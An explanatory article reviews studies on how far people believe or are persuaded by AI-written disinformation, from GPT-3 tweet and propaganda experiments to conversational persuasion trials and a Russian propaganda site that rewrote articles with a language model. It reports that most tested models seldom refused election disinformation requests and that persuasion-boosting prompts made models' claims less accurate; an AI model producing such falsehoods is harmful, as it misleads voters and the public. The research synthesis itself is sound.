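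GPT-3 trailed human writers here but led them in Zurich partly because the human writers were different. Spitale and colleagues acknowledge that their tweets came from random users, and suggest repeating the study with tweets by recognised public health institutions. The original propaganda articles came from people trying to persuade a foreign audience, but the articles contained typos and grammatical errors, and only 38.7% of respondents found them trustworthy.

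The two teams also handled GPT-3's failures differently. When GPT-3 didn't write what was asked for, Spitale and colleagues kept the text out of their quiz, while the 43.5% in the propaganda experiment includes such texts. Excluding them from that figure closes slightly more than half of the gap between the two studies.

The rest of the difference may come from what the studies measured. Someone who knows that the Earth is round will reject a flat-Earth tweet however well GPT-3 writes it. Most respondents probably knew little about American motives in Syria's oil regions, so an article could more easily change their answers. A high rejection rate in the quiz is therefore compatible with a large persuasive effect on less familiar subjects. Goldstein and colleagues measured agreement in the same survey in which people read the articles, so their results do not show how long that effect lasts.

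### Later models

Both experiments used GPT-3, so neither can show whether more capable models would widen the gap, as Spitale and colleagues thought they might. Later results depend heavily on which ability researchers test.

Later models are better at writing text that passes as human. In *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, Williams, Burke-Moore and colleagues tested 13 models, from OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) to Meta's Llama 3 (April 2024), on 2,340 people in Britain. Participants read made-up election disinformation, such as a report that a member of parliament had misused campaign funds, and labelled each item as human or AI. Half the items were written by people and half by a single model. Participants labelled the output of nine of the 13 models as human more than half the time. The rate was 62% for Llama 3 and 59%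 for Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro, both higher than for the items people wrote.

Newer models generally scored higher, though GPT-4 did worse than a GPT-3.5 model that OpenAI had released a few months earlier. Newer models also did not reliably refuse requests. Only three of the 13 models openly refused more than a tenth of the requests in any category.

None of this shows that people believe what the newer models write. The Zurich participants could not tell GPT-3's tweets from human ones, yet they rejected 89% of its false tweets. *Interrupting the Chain* (2026) tested both whether people could recognise AI text and whether they could judge its accuracy. Its participants often took text by GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o for human. Across all the models tested, they correctly judged the accuracy of 75.1% of the fake AI texts and 65.8% of the legitimate ones. Both figures are lower than GPT-3's in the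 Zurich quiz (89% and 84%), but the texts and participants were different, so newer models may not be the cause. Participants again had more trouble accepting true text than rejecting false text. GPT-4o was already an old model when the study appeared in August 2026, and none of the experiments discussed here repeats the Zurich quiz with a model from 2026.

There is much more evidence on persuasion, much of it from teams led by Kobi Hackenburg, a researcher at the University of Oxford. For *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) showed 25,982 US adults a single message of 150 to 250 words on a policy issue, written by a human researcher or one of 24 language models. A message by a model of average size shifted opinion by 5.8 points. Larger models were more persuasive, but with sharply diminishing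 returns. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, then among the most advanced models, were not significantly more persuasive than a model with only 7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). None of the 24 models were significantly more persuasive than the human researcher's messages.

The team tentatively suggests that larger models had gained mostly by writing coherently and sticking to the assigned position, which the best models already did perfectly. The propaganda experiment fits this explanation, since GPT-3 matched the original articles once its off-message ones were removed. If the explanation is right, better models can gain little more from a single short message, which counts against the prediction that GPT-4 and its successors would widen the gap. However, the team tested policy arguments, not deliberate falsehoods.

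Models seem to be more persuasive in conversation. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three further experiments, with 76,977 British adults and 19 models in all, for *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They found that a chat was more persuasive than a 200-word message, by 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5. Prompting a model to supply facts and evidence worked better than any other strategy they tried. But the methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

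Not all researchers find that conversation is more persuasive. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) report in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* that neither interactive messages nor messages tailored to the reader were clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

Newer models also do well against human campaigning. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) had chatbots argue for letting immigrants without legal status pay the lower college fees charged to state residents. The chatbots raised support by 20 points, while a campaign-style video of 30 to 60 seconds raised it by 13.5. An earlier experiment in a similar setting, using Claude 3.5, had found no significant difference between AI and human persuasion, so newer models may explain part of the lead. But a back-and-forth chat in which the AI typically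 wrote about 600 words is also very different from a short video.

The most demanding test is in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). The study compared several models, among them GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, with human persuaders who included professional canvassers and champion debaters. The AI moved opinion 4.6 points more than the debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and prepared for hours.

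The AI outperformed the debaters by writing far more. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the team held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over debaters they had coached on its methods fell from 4.1 points to zero. A tweet leaves even less room, so these results are not good evidence that current models write much more persuasive tweets than people do. The effects also faded. Among participants who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9.

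In these conversations, inaccurate claims were about as closely associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the claims were wrong. This is more worrying than anything in the Zurich quiz. The Zurich participants were much better at spotting falsehoods, but they had been asked to look for them, mostly on well-known subjects.

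### Other people and other settings

Quiz participants knew from the start that they would be scored, and they had to judge whether each tweet was accurate, which is more scrutiny than most people give a post while scrolling. Spitale and colleagues concede that they studied only English-speaking Facebook users and showed each tweet without its account's profile or earlier posts.

Bashardoust, Feuerriegel and Shrestha (2024), in *Comparing the willingness to share for human-generated vs. AI-generated fake news*, tested whether the Zurich result held in a different setting and found the opposite. They showed 988 US adults 20 false claims about COVID-19, ten written by people and ten by GPT-4, without revealing that all were false or that an AI had written some. Participants rated 49.6% of the human claims as accurate and 36.3% of GPT-4's. Their willingness to share was about the same for both,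 at just under 12%.

Both error rates are several times higher than the 8% and 11% in Zurich. Some of the difference must come from the design, because people who expect a mixture of true and false claims but see only false ones will probably accept a few too many. The difference still suggests that the low error rates in the Zurich quiz are weak evidence of how often people believe false posts elsewhere.

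Bashardoust and colleagues attribute the reversal to format. They suggest that tweets by people may contain grammatical mistakes that reveal them as false, whereas news usually has few mistakes whoever writes it. This explanation is not very convincing, because the examples they print from both sets are one-sentence claims that would fit easily in a tweet.

A more likely explanation is that the falsehoods came from different sources. The human claims came from fact-checking websites and an earlier study, so many had already attracted enough attention for someone to check them. GPT-4 received only an instruction to write an incorrect statement about COVID-19, so it had to invent the falsehood as well as word it. Before presenting their results, Bashardoust and colleagues mention that an AI's invented facts might not be convincing enough.

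Stefkovics and Gere (2026), in *Beliefs and sharing intentions of human- and AI-generated fake news*, avoided that problem. They gave GPT-4o existing true and false headlines about the war in Ukraine and had it write a short news item and create a picture for each. In May and June 2025, about 27,000 people in 27 European countries each rated eight items on a four-point scale from "not real at all" to "completely real". The pool included human and AI versions of the same story, but nobody saw both.

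AI items scored 2.40 on average and human items 2.34. The researchers had predicted the reverse, reasoning that people tend to distrust AI. As in the Zurich study, the AI versions scored slightly higher among both true and false items, but the gap among false items was only about 0.05 points. The difference between true and false items was 0.45 points, far larger than any difference between human and AI writing.

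| Experiment | Model | Source of the false or misleading claim | Human text | More believed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spitale and colleagues | GPT-3 | Mostly the assigned topic | Random tweets | GPT-3, by 3 points |
| Goldstein and colleagues | GPT-3 | The original propaganda | Covert propaganda | Human, by 3.9 points |
| Bashardoust and colleagues | GPT-4 | GPT-4 | Known false claims | Human, by 13.3 points |
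| Stefkovics and Gere | GPT-4o | Existing headlines | News items | GPT-4o, by about 0.05 on a four-point scale |

In the three experiments where the model was given a claim to work from, it scored within a few points of the human writers, above or below. It fell well behind only where it had to make up the false claim itself. This pattern is only a hypothesis, because it comes from four studies with different topics and measures, and the one where the model fell well behind compares just ten statements with ten others. If it holds, the 3-point lead in Zurich would depend on which human texts the researchers happened to choose.

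The European survey offers some evidence that the Zurich team's result holds for other people. The difference between human and AI items was small in every country and did not vary systematically between countries. It also stayed small across age, education and political outlook. But local experts had translated every item from English, which may have removed differences in style, and all the items were about one war.

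The survey does not show whether a profile or a posting history would help readers. Stefkovics and Gere also left out cues about the source's credibility, and they expect countries would differ more if people saw such cues.

### A working propaganda site

A Russian influence operation provided a test outside the laboratory. In December 2023 the BBC and Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub exposed DC Weekly, a website that posed as an American news outlet. *Generative propaganda* (2025) uses articles that Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, some of whom work at the Hub, had collected from the site before the exposure. Until 20 September 2023 the site copied stories almost word for word from outlets such as the Russian state broadcaster RT, and then its operators began rewriting stories with a language model. One article carried a notice that GPT-3 had generated it, but the notice was itself generated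 text and so is weak evidence of the exact version.

Daily output rose to about 2.4 times its earlier level. Wack and colleagues compared it with the busier part of the earlier period, because the site had slowed down in the two months before the switch. They cannot rule out that the operators changed other things at the same time.

They then tested whether the articles had become less effective. They showed 880 Americans articles about the war in Ukraine, ten from each period, laid out as they had been on the site. They measured persuasion much as Goldstein and colleagues had. Articles from both periods increased agreement with their main point. The older ones did so slightly more, but the difference was not significant, and readers found the website equally credible for both periods. A survey of this size could miss a difference of a few points. The comparison also mixes the effect of AI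 with that of a change in sources, since the site began drawing on Fox News when it began rewriting.

The model seems to have helped the operators publish more articles and control their slant, rather than write better prose. Before using it, they could only copy from outlets that already shared their views. Leaked instructions show that they asked the model for a cynical tone towards the American government and NATO. Most of the rewritten articles probably served to make the site look like a real newspaper. The operators planted more than a dozen invented stories among them. One, about Ukraine's President Zelensky buying luxury yachts, reached tens of thousands of people on social media, and members of the US Congress repeated it.
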